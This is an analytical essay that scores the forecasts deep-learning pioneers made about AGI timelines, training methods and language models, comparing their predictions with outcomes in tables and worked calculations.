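Gato used one set of weights to play video games, describe pictures, hold a clumsy conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It could not process sound and came more than two years after the deadline, though some readers have counted it as a confirmation of Legg's forecast. Legg said that he expected to see a proto-AGI, so his forecast required someone to build one, even if, as others have suggested, enough effort might have produced one in 2019. By 2025 large models handled pictures, sound and text together, and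 Google had adapted one to control robots. So the forecast missed by about five years, even though every ability on the list existed somewhere by 2019.

Legg also said that one sign of human-level AI getting close would be a machine that could learn to play a wide range of games from the screen and transfer its understanding from one game to another. In 2015, DeepMind published a system that learned 49 Atari games from the screen, but it had to learn each game from scratch, so it met only the easier half of his condition.

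### How the dates turned out

The table below leaves out refusals to give a date and claims too vague to judge, such as Legg's guess that machine learning would fill the role of the cortex by 2019.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: neural networks work in six months | 1970s, recalled in 2024 | Six months later, repeatedly | Missed |
| Legg: supercomputers reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second | 2009 | 2020 | Close, two years late |
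| Legg: desktops reach 10¹⁵ | 2009 | Early 2020s | Missed at ordinary precision |
| Legg: no practical theory of safe AI | 2009 | Early 2020s | Right |
| Legg: an impressive proto-AGI | 2011 | End of 2019 | Missed by about five years |
| LeCun: data science departments at many top universities | February 2014 | 2024 | Right |
| LeCun: dialogue, self-driving cars and robots as the biggest applications | May 2014 | 2024 | Right about dialogue |
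| Ng: half of searches by speech or image | September 2014 | 2019 | Almost certainly missed |
| Hinton: a system tells the story of a YouTube video | November 2014 | November 2019 | Missed by about four years |
| Schmidhuber: serious robot uses of recurrent networks | March 2015 | 2020 | Laboratory only, and he said "might" |
| Schmidhuber: brain-sized networks at a reasonable price | March 2015 | About 2025 | Missed |
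| Schmidhuber: computers 10,000 times faster for the money | March 2015 | 2035 | Open |
| Legg: roughly human-level AI | 2009 and 2011 | Median near the end of 2027 | Open |

Nearly all the wrong forecasts were too early. The pioneers were right that a new ability or a faster machine would come, but they expected it too soon, usually by two to five years in the forecasts from 2009 onwards. The two clear successes were about university departments and the absence of a theory, and neither required guessing when a machine would learn something. A dozen forecasts that happened to survive can't establish a general rule. They do count against the idea that the pioneers were unusually good at judging timing, because something predicted in five years that arrives four years late has taken nearly twice as long as forecast.

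### How a mean of 2028 became "50% by 2028"

People began misreporting Legg's forecast soon after he published it. In the blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Al Fin gave the dates and the 90% range correctly but wrote that Legg expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. Legg had been talking about the fastest machine in the world.

By 2023, IBTimes UK had reduced Legg's curve to a single number, a 50% chance by 2028, which it attributed to his 2011 blog. The blog post had given 2028 as the mean, which in a lopsided curve isn't the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The error is small, since the median is only about a year earlier, and Legg did give 2028 as his 50% date when he answered the list of questions. IBTimes UK therefore reported his view fairly but cited the wrong document. It left out the rest of the curve, including the 10%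 chance he once gave to dates after 2050.

The target has also changed. In 2009 it was "roughly human level AGI". On a podcast in December 2025, Legg gave a 50% chance by 2028 of what he called minimal AGI, a system that can do the mental work most people can typically do. Full AGI, which would match even the greatest scientists and composers, would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The profile *Shane Legg*, on the website Frontier Voices, applies the new term to the 2009 forecast, stating that Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 "back in 2009", and calls such consistency unusual.

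"Roughly human level" may well have meant the level of an ordinary human, in which case "minimal AGI" is a clearer name for the same thing. Legg did not define the phrase precisely enough in 2009 to tell. If he meant the full range of human ability, his forecast has since moved later, to the early 2030s. Anyone judging the forecast should choose between these readings before the result is known, so that they aren't tempted to pick the one that fits it.

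Repeating the same number for years isn't quite the same as leaving a forecast unchanged, either. The 2011 curve gives a 57% chance by the end of 2028, but part of that belonged to years that have passed. Suppose someone still believed the curve at the end of 2025 and had learned nothing except that human-level AI had not arrived. The chance by the end of 2028 would then be

(0.57 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 33%,

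where 0.36 is the probability that the curve had assigned to the years up to 2025. By saying 50%, Legg was being considerably more optimistic about the speed of progress than his old curve, or else he was aiming at an easier target. He had seen fourteen years of evidence by then, so he had every reason to revise his view. But it was a revision, and "he has said the same thing since 2009" hides it.

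In December 2026 the forecast is still open, and it looks much better than it did when Legg made it. AI systems now do a lot of written, mathematical and programming work better than most people, and a date in the late 2020s is no longer eccentric. They don't yet pass the test he proposed in 2025, in which teams of people with full access to a system search for months and fail to find an ordinary mental task that it can't do. People still find such tasks much faster. If no system passes by the end of 2028, that will be only weak evidence against his 2011 curve, which gave that outcome a 43% chance. There would be strong evidence against the curve only if human-level AI had still not arrived by about 2040.

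## The methods they expected to succeed

Most of the pioneers' claims about methods can now be judged, though it is too early to judge Legg's date for human-level AI. Their expertise should have helped them more with methods than with dates, because designing and training networks was their daily work.

### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 most researchers believed that a network with many layers could not learn much if its weights started out random. Hinton proposed training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. Hinton, Osindero and Teh tested this method on handwritten digits in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), using a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights.

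"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" (2006) describes a network meant to infer the hidden causes of an image. It illustrates the difficulty with a house that suddenly jumps, either because of an earthquake or because a truck has hit it. The two causes are unrelated, and each has odds of about 1 in 22,000. Once the house has jumped, they become linked, because evidence of an earthquake removes the need for a truck to explain the jump. Such links make it hard to infer each cause separately, and a layer of 500 hidden units has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, possible combinations of causes.

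Hinton and his colleagues got round this with a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible units, one layer of hidden units and no connections within a layer. Given an image, the computer can then set each hidden unit without considering the others. The learning rule is

change in wᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with real data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ in the network's own output,

where vᵢ is a visible unit, hⱼ is a hidden unit, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them and the angle brackets mean an average. A connection grows stronger if its two units are on together more often with real images than with images that the network generates. Once the first layer had learned, they froze it, treated its outputs as new data and trained the next layer on those. In the version that became popular, backpropagation then fine-tuned the whole network with labelled examples.

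The network got 1.25% of the test digits wrong, compared with 1.5% for the best ordinary backpropagation networks and 1.4% for a support vector machine. That is 25 and 15 fewer errors per 10,000 digits. The comparison left out methods with built-in knowledge of images, and Simard's convolutional network had reached an error rate of 0.4% three years earlier. But the result showed that deep networks could be trained at all, and it brought researchers back to them.

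This first stage, which came to be called pretraining, soon proved useful in speech recognition. According to the review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), a pretrained network set a record on a small-vocabulary speech test in 2009, and Android phones were using later versions of it by 2012.

Hinton's students then won the ImageNet competition with a network trained only on labelled photographs. In their 2012 paper with Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they explained that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to keep things simple, "even though we expect that it will help". The method was already becoming unnecessary, and by 2015 Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had concluded that only small datasets needed it.

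One reason was a simpler kind of unit. Older networks passed each total through an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so after ten layers they alone shrink the learning signal to at most

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001

of its original size. The newer rectified linear unit computes max(0, z), which has a slope of 1 whenever the unit is on. Bengio's own group showed in 2011 that it made deep networks easy to train without pretraining. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, called this "an unexpected and pleasant surprise".

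The size of the starting weights mattered too. In a 2015 podcast transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever said scientists had not paid enough attention to it. If the weights are so small that each layer halves the signal, about a thousandth of it is left after ten layers, and learning can't begin because the output shows hardly any trace of the input. If they are so large that each layer doubles the signal, it grows about a thousandfold and training becomes unstable. On this account, choosing better random starting weights would largely have removed the obstacle that pretraining was supposed to overcome. Sutskever added that noticing this years earlier would still not have made neural networks useful.

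Learning from unlabelled data later returned in language models. In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining, before people fine-tuned them for particular tasks. *Deep Learning for AI* says that pretraining no longer matters much for getting deep networks to train, but is very important for performance on new examples. Pretraining also worked for images in 2021, when researchers at Facebook hid three-quarters of each photograph, trained a network to fill in the gaps, and got better results on ImageNet than by training with labels alone. Hinton's 2012 expectation was therefore right in the end, although the successful methods were not the ones he had in mind. They train all the layers together by backpropagation and don't use Boltzmann machines.

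LeCun had doubted Boltzmann machines from early on. In his 2014 Reddit session, as FastML reports, he called them a "beautifully simple concept" that didn't scale well. In a later interview that VoiceTube transcribed, Hinton recalled thinking that using labels at all was a mistake, and said he still believed most learning should do without them.

### Pooling and capsules

Hinton was also unhappy with convolutional networks, which had just won him the ImageNet competition. In his November 2014 Reddit session, he said that their pooling operation was "a big mistake" and that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster", according to KDnuggets.

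Pooling shrinks an image as it passes through the network. Max-pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest output in each small patch of a feature detector's outputs. If four neighbouring outputs are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, it passes on 0.9. That value indicates that the feature is present, but not which of the four places it was in. After three rounds, the feature could be in any of 64 places. This helps the network recognise a cat that has moved slightly to the left, but it also discards the spatial relations that distinguish a face from a jumble of eyes and noses.

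Hinton wanted to replace ordinary layers with "capsules", small groups of neurons that he compared to columns in the cortex. A capsule outputs several numbers that give whether a part is present and its position, size and orientation. The network then uses each part to predict where the whole object should be, so a nose and a mouth each give a prediction for the face. Suppose that a face's position and orientation take six numbers and that two predictions would agree on each number by chance one time in ten. They would agree on all six by chance only one time in a million, so agreement is strong evidence of a face.

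It's an attractive argument, but it has not produced a better vision system. In 2017, Hinton and two colleagues published a well-known version of capsules that recognized digits very well, but it was slow and nobody made it competitive on large collections of photographs. The interviewer in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research* (2021) remarked that capsules "had sort of faded from view" before Hinton revived them in a new form in late 2019. That form did not catch on either.

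Hinton also suggested in 2014 that capsules might resist deliberately misleading images, which can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich (KDnuggets, *Geoff Hinton AMA*). Michels and colleagues tested this in 2019 and found that capsule networks were as easy to fool as convolutional ones.

Hinton's criticism of pooling held up better than his proposed replacement. Vision transformers, which Google introduced in 2020, cut an image into patches, keep track of each patch's position and don't use max-pooling. But Hinton's views at the time are hard to reconcile. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which he co-wrote, describes a network that used max-pooling and reports that overlapping the pooled regions lowered its error rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. In February 2015, three months after calling pooling a mistake, he, LeCun and Bengio submitted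 the *Nature* review, which lists it among the "four key ideas" behind convolutional networks. His coauthors may have overruled him, or he may have seen no conflict in considering pooling both a key idea and a mistake.

### Why long sequences were hard

The pioneers were at their best when explaining why something didn't work. In 1994 Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi argued that a recurrent network trained by gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to reduce error in small steps, would have difficulty learning to connect events far apart in a sequence. Hochreiter had found the same problem in his 1991 diploma thesis.

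To learn that the first word of a passage affects the last, training has to pass an error signal back through every step in between. Each step multiplies the signal by some factor. Over 100 steps,

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, and 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000.

The signal therefore nearly vanishes or explodes. Bengio and his colleagues also showed that the vanishing follows from storing information reliably. To do that, a network must damp out small disturbances, so the factor has to be below 1. This also damps out the error signal from the distant past, so the more robust a network's memory is, the harder it is to train the network to store the right information.

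Bengio, Simard and Frasconi were right in 1994 that ordinary recurrent networks have difficulty learning long-term dependencies through gradient descent. They tried alternatives such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer of the bad ones. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM kept gradient descent and changed the architecture. Its memory cell copies its contents to the next step with a weight of exactly 1, so they neither shrink nor grow over many steps. Other units learn when to add to the cell and when to clear it. LSTMs became the leading method for speech and translation in the mid-2010s, nearly twenty years after the design was published.

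Sutskever and James Martens tried a different cure in 2011. They kept the ordinary recurrent network and improved the way it learned, using what is called a second-order method. Gradient descent looks only at the slope of the error. A second-order method also considers how the slope changes, by approximating the error E near the current weights w as

E(w + d) ≈ E(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where d is the proposed step, g is the slope in every direction and H, the Hessian, records the curvature. The best step then solves Hd = −g.

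Second-order methods have the greatest advantage over gradient descent in a long, narrow valley. Suppose the curvature is 100 across the valley and 0.01 along it. Gradient descent must take small steps to avoid bouncing off the sides. With a step size of 0.01, each step along the valley covers a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes about 6,900 steps. A second-order method can reach the bottom in one step. But a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Martens's version calculates only the matrix's effect on particular directions, without ever writing the matrix out, which is why he called it "Hessian-free".

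Sutskever, Martens and Hinton used Hessian-free optimization in 2011 to train a network that wrote text one character at a time. Two years later, the same three and a colleague found that gradient descent with momentum, which builds up speed when successive steps go in the same direction, did about as well if they chose the starting weights carefully. Very few people train large networks with Hessian-free methods today.

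Yet this abandoned method led Sutskever to his most successful belief. In 2010 Martens had trained a ten-layer network without pretraining. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*), Sutskever recalled thinking "this is it". He had told Beyer (2015) much the same story in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, saying he had learned from the work that a very large, deep network trained on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed". He gave both accounts after ImageNet, but he did act on the belief in 2012.

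### "Success is guaranteed"

Sutskever made the fullest case for this belief in a talk at the NIPS conference in Montreal in December 2014. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, had used one LSTM to turn an English sentence into a long list of numbers and another to turn that list into French. He began the talk by asking the more general question of why a deep network should be able to do such things at all.

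A set of slides credited to him, which Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Success is the only possible outcome*, used in a course at Toronto, gives the argument step by step:

1. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People can do simple perceptual tasks, such as recognising an object, in a tenth of a second.
3. The brain must therefore do these tasks in no more than ten steps, though a huge number of neurons may work at once in each step.
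4. A layer of an artificial network does roughly what the brain does in one step.
5. So a big ten-layer network can do anything that a person can do in a tenth of a second.

This argument supports only the claim that suitable weights exist. Sutskever treated finding them as a separate problem, and compared networks with other ways of writing a program. Python can express any computation, but when he made the slides, nobody had a procedure that could reliably turn examples into the right Python code. Logistic regression, which is like a network with a single layer, is easy to train but can't express much. Deep networks seemed both powerful and trainable. Sutskever ended the talk by saying that with a very big dataset and a very big network, success is guaranteed.

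The argument from slow neurons is clever but less rigorous than it sounds. Sutskever told Beyer that it was old and that he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had made a similar argument in 1982, but for tasks that take several hundred milliseconds. At a few milliseconds per step, that allowed about a hundred steps, rather than ten. The argument's fourth step is also doubtful. In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a realistic model of a single cortical neuron. If each firing requires that many layers, ten firings would require 50 to 80.

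In 2024 Sutskever gave a simpler explanation, saying he had talked about ten layers because those were the networks people knew how to train. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, an early report of talks by Sutskever and Jeff Dean, supports this. It reports that eight to ten layers worked well in practice, without much theory to justify the number. Both speakers limited their claim to perception, assumed enough training data, and admitted that the excitement was based on experiments.

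Sutskever had said that ten layers would be enough for perception, but deeper networks soon did better. The ImageNet winner had eight layers in 2012, a leading entry had 19 in 2014, and the 2015 winner used networks of up to 152. His claim still left open that deeper networks might be easier to train. In 2021 a 12-layer network with several parallel branches got over 80% of ImageNet photographs right on its first guess, far more than the 2012 winner. So his claim about perception was roughly right, but it poorly predicted the networks people would build.

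Hinton drew a stronger conclusion from the brain, saying in his 2014 session that it understands sentences with "surprisingly little serial depth", meaning few steps in a row, and that artificial networks should do the same. The field instead moved toward more serial steps. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, and today's reasoning models also write out thousands of words before answering, each of which requires another pass through the network. Sutskever anticipated this in August 2015, when he told Beyer that models capable of more sequential computation should be even more successful.

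The prediction that "success is guaranteed" is harder to score because any failure can be blamed on an unmet condition, including the large enough budget for graphics processors that the Toronto slides add. It was excellent advice, because researchers who followed it knew what to do next when a network disappointed them, and for a decade making everything bigger usually helped.

Some other pioneers would have given different advice. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng (2024) distinctly remembers Bengio advising him around 2008 to concentrate on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. Ng pursued scaling anyway because a graph made by two members of his group showed a range of models improving as they grew. He was recalling this sixteen years later, and the story flatters him, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Bengio, one of the three Turing Award winners,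 argued against the most important methodological bet of the following decade.

### Sutskever's own score, ten years later

In November 2024, NeurIPS (2024) gave Sutskever, Vinyals and Le a Test of Time award, and on 13 December Sutskever returned to the conference to review what they had got right. He showed the 2014 slides, so the audience didn't have to rely on his memory of what he had said.

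He thought the core had held up: a network that predicts text one word at a time, a large model and a large dataset. He was less kind about the engineering. The LSTM, he joked, was what poor researchers used before transformers. He also regretted pipelining, in which each layer runs on its own graphics processor and passes results to the next one as soon as they are ready. His team had got a 3.5-fold speed-up from eight processors, which means that each did

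3.5 / 8 ≈ 44%

of the useful work it could have done alone. Sutskever now called this unwise, but he was perhaps too hard on himself. Developers still use improved forms of pipelining when a model is too big for one machine. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model that way and released it two weeks after his talk.

He said the promise of guaranteed success had, on a charitable view, come true. He then predicted, again without giving a date, that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to learn from.

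The award announcement credited the 2014 paper with inspiring later improvements based on attention, a method that lets a network choose which parts of its input to use. The credit is reasonable if those improvements mean the transformer of 2017. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio posted a paper applying attention to translation nine days before Sutskever's team posted theirs. Bengio's group therefore came closer to the architecture that later prevailed, although Sutskever's attitude towards scale was more like the one the field adopted.

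### What they expected in 2015

Sutskever gave two interviews in 2015, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published their review in *Nature* that May. These statements came just after the period this report covers, but they show what the pioneers believed at its end.

Sutskever was enthusiastic about supervised learning and puzzled by unsupervised learning. In his conversation with Beyer, he called unsupervised learning "mysterious" and said he couldn't even articulate what he wanted from it. It had not yet made a profound difference in any important application. Speech recognition had been the best candidate, but larger collections of labelled speech had made pretraining less useful there too. He still expected progress on unsupervised learning to bring an enormous range of new applications, and suspected that the explanation was "right under our noses".

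He also said that success would mean a system first learning without labels and then doing a supervised task more accurately than it otherwise could. OpenAI's first GPT, which Sutskever helped to create, met this unusually clear standard in 2018. It learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and, after fine-tuning, set records on nine of twelve language tests. His example in 2015, though, had been a computer that watched YouTube videos and then recognised objects.

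Attention was the other thing that excited him. For each step of its work, the network produces a query q, compares it with a key kᵢ for every word in the input, and turns the results into weights:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ).

It then averages the information stored with the words, using these weights. If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. Every step of the calculation is smooth, so backpropagation can train the network to give more weight to the relevant words.

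Sutskever worried about speed, because attention has to go through the whole input at every step. He thought this was fine for a sentence of 100 words but impractical for a document of 10,000. If the output is as long as the input, a text 100 times longer needs 100² = 10,000 times as many comparisons. That is still a lot of computation, but faster chips and better software made it practical. By 2024 Google had a model that could take in more than a million words or word fragments at once.

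The *Nature* review predicted in its last section that unsupervised learning would become "far more important in the longer term", since people and animals learn mostly by observing the world. It also predicted that much of the progress in vision would come from combining convolutional networks with recurrent ones that learn by trial and error where to look, as the eye does, and that recurrent networks would get much better at language once they learned to attend to one part of a text at a time.

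The prediction about vision failed. Most successful systems process the whole image at once, and choosing where to look has remained a minor technique. The prediction about language was partly right. Attention brought the expected improvement, but it worked so well that researchers removed the recurrent network it was meant to assist. The review's remarks on unsupervised learning, which fill only three sentences of that section, proved the most accurate.

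### Did they foresee how language models would work?

Before 2015, the pioneers did not write about several parts of today's language models. The most important is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It drops recurrence and relies on stacked layers of attention, so a computer can process all the words of a training text in parallel. Researchers discovered in 2020 that a large enough language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. This idea also seems to be absent from the pioneers' early texts.

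Schmidhuber deserves some credit for the transformer. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that a network he had proposed in 1991 is mathematically equivalent to a simplified transformer. That is good evidence that he had an important idea early, but he didn't predict in 1991 that this design, rather than the LSTM he worked on later, would take over the field.

Admirers sometimes credit the pioneers with expectations they didn't state. Sutskever said in 2015 that extending deep learning from images to sequences was "mainly a technicality". Ten years later, Interconnects took this as a sign that the transformer's success wouldn't have surprised him, while admitting that this was "a stretch". It is a stretch, because someone who thinks the architecture is a technicality has no particular reason to expect one architecture to win.

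Hinton predicted that he would be surprised. He said in 2014 that the long-term future of machine learning was quite likely to be something most researchers would consider ridiculous and reject as a NIPS paper. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, however, appeared at NIPS in 2017.

It is harder to judge whether predicting that unsupervised learning would matter counts as foreseeing language models, but there is a good case for giving the pioneers some credit. Bengio had trained neural networks to predict the next word, without labels, since 2000. The pioneers also gave the right reason for their prediction, that unlabelled data is much more plentiful than labelled data. They were still making this argument in 2015, when systems trained on labelled data were winning nearly every competition.

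The claim about unsupervised learning was so broad that many different outcomes would have confirmed it, including robots that learned physics by watching videos and image classifiers that needed only ten labelled photographs of each animal. Those outcomes were much closer to what the pioneers usually described. They mostly valued unsupervised learning as a way to prepare a network for some other task, such as recognising objects. Few people imagined that predicting text would itself produce a system that could write programs and answer questions about law. The pioneers deserve credit for identifying the right source of data, but they predicted only a general direction and left open which data, objective and abilities would matter.

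The table below scores the main claims. "Partly held" means that a claim was right in one respect and wrong in another, or that it was too vague to be clearly wrong.

| Claim | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent struggles to teach ordinary recurrent networks long-range connections | Bengio and two colleagues, 1994 | Held |
| Deep networks should learn one layer at a time before fine-tuning | Hinton and colleagues, 2006 | Failed |
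| Second-order methods are the way to train recurrent networks | Martens and Sutskever, 2011 | Failed |
| Unsupervised pretraining will help with ImageNet | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012 | Partly held, years later and by other methods |
| Pooling is a big mistake | Hinton, 2014 | Partly held |
| Capsules are a better basis for vision | Hinton, 2014 | Failed so far |
| Networks should need few steps in a row | Hinton, 2014 | Failed |
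| Ten layers can match a tenth of a second of human perception | Sutskever, 2014 | Partly held |
| A big network and a big dataset guarantee success | Sutskever, 2014 | Partly held |
| LSTMs are the way to handle sequences | Sutskever, 2014 | Partly held, until about 2017 |
| Unsupervised learning will become far more important | LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015 | Held |
| Recurrent networks with attention will transform language processing | LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015 | Partly held |
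| Vision will progress through networks that learn where to look | LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015 | Failed |
| More sequential computation will make models more successful | Sutskever, 2015 | Held |

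## What they expected of language

The pioneers' claims about methods did not cover what the resulting machines would be able to do. Today's language models hold conversations, write programs and solve problems, and they acquire most of these abilities by learning to predict the next word. Well before 2015, several pioneers built small networks that predicted text, but this does not show that they expected large ones to hold conversations.

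### Two networks of the 1980s

Hinton now describes his family-tree network as an ancestor of large language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. He tested the network on four facts it had not seen, running the test twice from different starting weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other.

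The network gave each English person nearly the same internal code as the Italian in the matching position, so what it learned about one family helped it with the other. None of the six units that encoded the first person represented that person's sex. That information was unnecessary because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer.

*Hinton*, a third party's notes on one of his recent lectures, summarises how he connects this network to current systems. Each word becomes a list of features, and the features "shake hands" to predict the next word. This is a fair account of what the two have in common, since a large language model also starts by turning words into learned lists of numbers and combines them to make a prediction.

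But the 1986 network was not quite a language model. A language model divides a total probability of 100% among the possible next words. If Colin has two aunts and either is equally likely to come next, each should get 50%. Hinton wanted the output to show every correct answer, so his network had to fully activate the outputs for both aunts. He considered letting a network pick one at random, which is closer to how chatbots produce text, but decided against it for this design.

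Hinton made no forecast about predicting text in the paper. In a footnote, he explained why real words would be far harder for a network than the 24 people in his simulation. Many words, such as "bank", are ambiguous, so a network has to work out their meanings together, from the whole phrase or sentence. He was right, and modern language models do this, but he presented it as a limitation of his simulation. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, a book chapter McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton published the same year, lists understanding language among the things people do far better than machines. So language was already one of Hinton's goals in 1986, though he did not say when or how machines would master it.

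NETtalk learned to pronounce English from real text. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) slid a window of seven letters along each sentence and trained the network to give the sound of the middle letter. The network had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. After 50 passes through 1,024 words spoken by a first-grade child, it got 95% of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child, it got 78% right.

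Those percentages are for single letters. If mistakes were independent, the chance of getting a five-letter word entirely right would be

0.95⁵ ≈ 77% on the training words, and 0.78⁵ ≈ 29% on the new ones.

The speech was easier to follow than this suggests, because when the network got a sound wrong, it usually produced a similar one. Early in training it used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so it babbled. NETtalk had no information about what any word meant, but the babbling understandably impressed people.

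Sejnowski and Rosenberg were modest about what would follow. They called NETtalk a research tool and said it was too simple to be a good model of how children learn to read, since children can already talk when they start. They said that reaching a human standard would require combining information from several words at once. At most, they hinted that networks might one day translate, by remarking that pronunciation, with its mixture of rules and exceptions, has something in common with translation, which researchers had traditionally tackled with explicit rules.

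### From counting words to predicting them

For most of the 1990s and 2000s the standard language model was an n-gram model, which simply counts. To estimate the chance that word w follows a history h of a few words, it computes

P(w | h) = (times h was followed by w) / (times h appeared).

Most histories never appear in the training text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences, while a typical training text of the time had between a million and a few hundred million words. When a history was missing, engineers fell back on shorter ones.

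Bengio, Réjean Ducharme, Pascal Vincent and Christian Jauvin published a neural alternative, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, in 2003. Their network learned a list of numbers for each word, joined the lists for the last few words, and used them to calculate the probability that each word in the vocabulary would come next. Words used in similar ways ended up with similar numbers, so training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom could improve the network's predictions for a sentence about a dog running in a room, even if that sentence wasn't in the training data.

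Researchers score such models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per word. A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. On a collection of about a million words, Bengio and his colleagues reached a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On a larger collection of news stories, the improvement was smaller, from 117 to 109, and training took about three weeks on 40 processors.

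They wanted faster training so that they could use hundreds of millions of words. They also wanted models to use more of the preceding text, perhaps with recurrent networks. They expected better language models to help with tasks like speech recognition, but did not suggest that a good enough model would understand what it read or answer questions about it.

Nine years later the advantage still looked small. Tomáš Mikolov, a Czech researcher who had just finished a doctorate on neural language models, compared a network of Bengio's type with a good model based on counts of five-word sequences. On newspaper text, the network reached a perplexity of 140.2, against 141.2 for the counting model. Combining the two lowered perplexity to 116.7, so the network had learned something that the counting model had missed. Still, on those figures the network looked like a useful component for a speech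 recogniser and little more.

### Five days on eight graphics cards

*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) describes a network that predicts text one character at a time. Its score, in bits per character, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. Guessing at random among the 86 characters would score log₂ 86 ≈ 6.4 bits. A score of 1.6 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 2⁻¹·⁶ ≈ 33% for the right character.

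They changed the ordinary recurrent network so that each character could alter how the network updated its memory. If the network has read "fix" and then reads "i", the next letter is likely to be "n", but only because "fix" could be the stem of a verb and "i" has followed it. Together, these two facts give more than twice as much evidence for "n" as either gives alone. With roughly equal numbers of weights, this design scored 1.56 bits on one test, better than the 1.65 of an ordinary recurrent network.

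The full network had 1,500 hidden units and 4.9 million weights. Training it on about 100 million characters took five days on eight graphics cards. They compared it with the sequence memoizer, a statistical method that matches earlier strings of text, and with PAQ, a compression program that combines many hand-picked predictors and has some built-in knowledge of words. Lower scores are better in this comparison.

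| Text | Sequence memoizer | PAQ | Network | Network with about ten times more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| New York Times | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Machine learning papers | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.31 | Not tested |

The network narrowly beat the memoizer and clearly lost to PAQ. The extra text hardly helped, which Sutskever and colleagues took to mean that 100 million characters were already enough to train a network of that size.

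The model could also close brackets about 30 characters after opening them, which its rivals could not do. When the team had it score all 5,040 possible orders of seven consecutive words from *Anna Karenina*, it ranked the correct order first 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the memoizer. But its writing was fluent nonsense. The most intriguing of its nearly ten attempts to continue "The meaning of life is" was "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction".

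Sutskever, Martens and Hinton mentioned two practical uses, compressing files and helping people with physical disabilities use computers. They also discussed, as speculation, the view of the AI theorist Marcus Hutter that perfect compression of text would require an understanding "equivalent to intelligence". A model can improve at first by noticing that "milk" often follows "cow". Beyond a certain point, they argued, it can improve only by understanding more of what the text means.

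In their last paragraph they imagined networks with millions of units and billions of connections, and wrote that it was "possible that brute force alone would be sufficient" for a higher standard of performance. Together these two remarks come close to the reasoning behind modern language models, which is that bigger networks predict better and that beyond some point better prediction requires understanding. But they made the remarks in different parts of the paper and didn't draw the conclusion. They probably used "performance" to mean lower numbers in the table above.

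They added that such networks would need "considerably more computational power", but did not estimate how much. Each of their graphics cards could do about a trillion operations a second at best, so five days on eight cards comes to at most 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, or roughly 90,000 times as many. That is between 16 and 17 doublings, which would have taken about 26 years, until 2037, at the rate of hardware improvement that Simard and his colleagues had estimated in 2003. OpenAI reached that level in nine years, partly because it could pay for thousands of chips at once. So even someone who had known the right factor in 2011 could easily have been 17 years out, this time by underestimating the pace of progress.

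### What Hinton told his students

Hinton (2011) went further in a lecture to students in Toronto, *Modeling text using a recurrent neural network*, than he did in print. He proposed "understand all the text on the web" as a good problem for showing the power of recurrent networks. He argued that to do this really well, a network that predicts the next word has to model the beliefs of whoever wrote the text.

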